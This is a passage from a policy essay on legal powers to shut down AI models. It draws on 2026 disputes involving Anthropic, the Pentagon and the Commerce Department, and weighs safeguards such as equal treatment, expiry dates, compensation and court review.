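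The comparison with internet shutdowns is limited because they cut off almost everyone's communication, while an order against one AI model leaves its users free to choose another. Such an order is therefore better suited to hurting a particular company than to silencing a population. A government may also have a better reason to want the power to shut down AI models, since internet shutdowns rarely prevent anything as serious as an AI agent attacking a power grid.

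### The case for a narrow law

Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that officials already have this power. In 2026 the US government used a trade statute and two procurement laws against Anthropic, and threatened to use a fourth. Congress wrote none of these laws for this purpose, and their limits are hard to predict. Rejecting a shutdown law would leave all four in place. A specific law could set out what officials must prove, whom they must tell and when an order ends.

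Amodei, who heads the company that suffered most from discretionary power in 2026, made a similar case days before the June order. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

A new law with strict conditions does not constrain an official who can still send an export letter, which is subject to hardly any conditions. A government in a hurry, or one with a bad motive, would use whichever power has the fewest. A narrow law therefore protects companies only if it also forbids officials to use the older powers for the same purpose.

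Congress passed an exclusivity clause in 1978, making the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretapping laws the exclusive means of conducting certain surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps outside that system, and his lawyers argued that Congress had permitted them when it voted for military force after the attacks. Congress restated the rule in 2008. An exclusivity clause can't stop a determined president, but it makes a breach easier to identify and gives a court a clear rule to apply.

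### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

| Safeguard | Pentagon's label | June order | Cutting off foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Little effect, since officials had announced their motives | Large effect, since outsiders could have repeated the test | Little effect where the demand is already public |
| Equal treatment of similar models | Large effect | Large effect | None, if officials treat all models alike but single out a country |
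| Expiry | Some, since the label is permanent | Some, since officials would have had to justify a renewal | Little, if a renewal is easy |
| Compensation | Possibly large | Probably none | None, unless foreign customers can claim |
| Court review | Blocked one label but not the other | None, since the order ended first | Little, unless the customer can sue at home |

A rule requiring equal treatment of comparable models would probably have made the most difference. In the Pentagon's case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models, so the rule would have left distrust of Anthropic as its only justification. In June, Commerce would have had to try Amazon's technique on other models. If its results had matched Anthropic's, it would have had to restrict several American companies or explain why Fable 5 was different. It might have had a good explanation, given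 Fable's close relation to Mythos 5. The rule should let officials stop the first model immediately and test the others within a few days, because testing them all first could take too long. It also needs a safeguard against officials shutting down every similar model to look fair.

Reasons help most when the company receives them before the order or within hours of it. Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked. Officials would sometimes have to keep the details of a jailbreak secret, but they could still publish the type of danger, the models they had tested and the results.

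An expiry date would have made Commerce reconsider the June order sooner. Under a 72-hour limit, the order would have expired on the evening of 15 June, the day Anthropic's technical staff met officials, though Commerce might well have renewed it. India's experience suggests that a time limit does little if officials can renew an order without anyone else's approval.

**Compensation** could deter misuse of shutdown powers, depending on when it is paid and who pays it. The main law for challenging American agencies lets courts cancel a decision but not award damages. Anthropic told Lin that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and liability on that scale might have made officials more careful. But a scheme that paid only after a court found an order unlawful would have paid nothing in June, when the government withdrew its order before any judge had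 ruled on it. Congress could let companies and customers claim even after officials withdraw an order. An official facing a real emergency might then hesitate over the cost. Paying claims from a central fund would reduce that hesitation but also weaken the deterrent.

In San Francisco, Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 27 days after Hegseth announced them. The appeals court took until late September to rule on the parallel label, and then deferred to the Pentagon. Sending all challenges to one court would stop officials from getting a second chance under another law, but the outcome of this dispute would then have depended on which court Congress chose. For review to work, judges must also examine whether the stated danger was the real reason. The appeals court read the law as making a supplier's motives irrelevant, and by deferring to the Pentagon it left the government's motives largely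 unexamined too.
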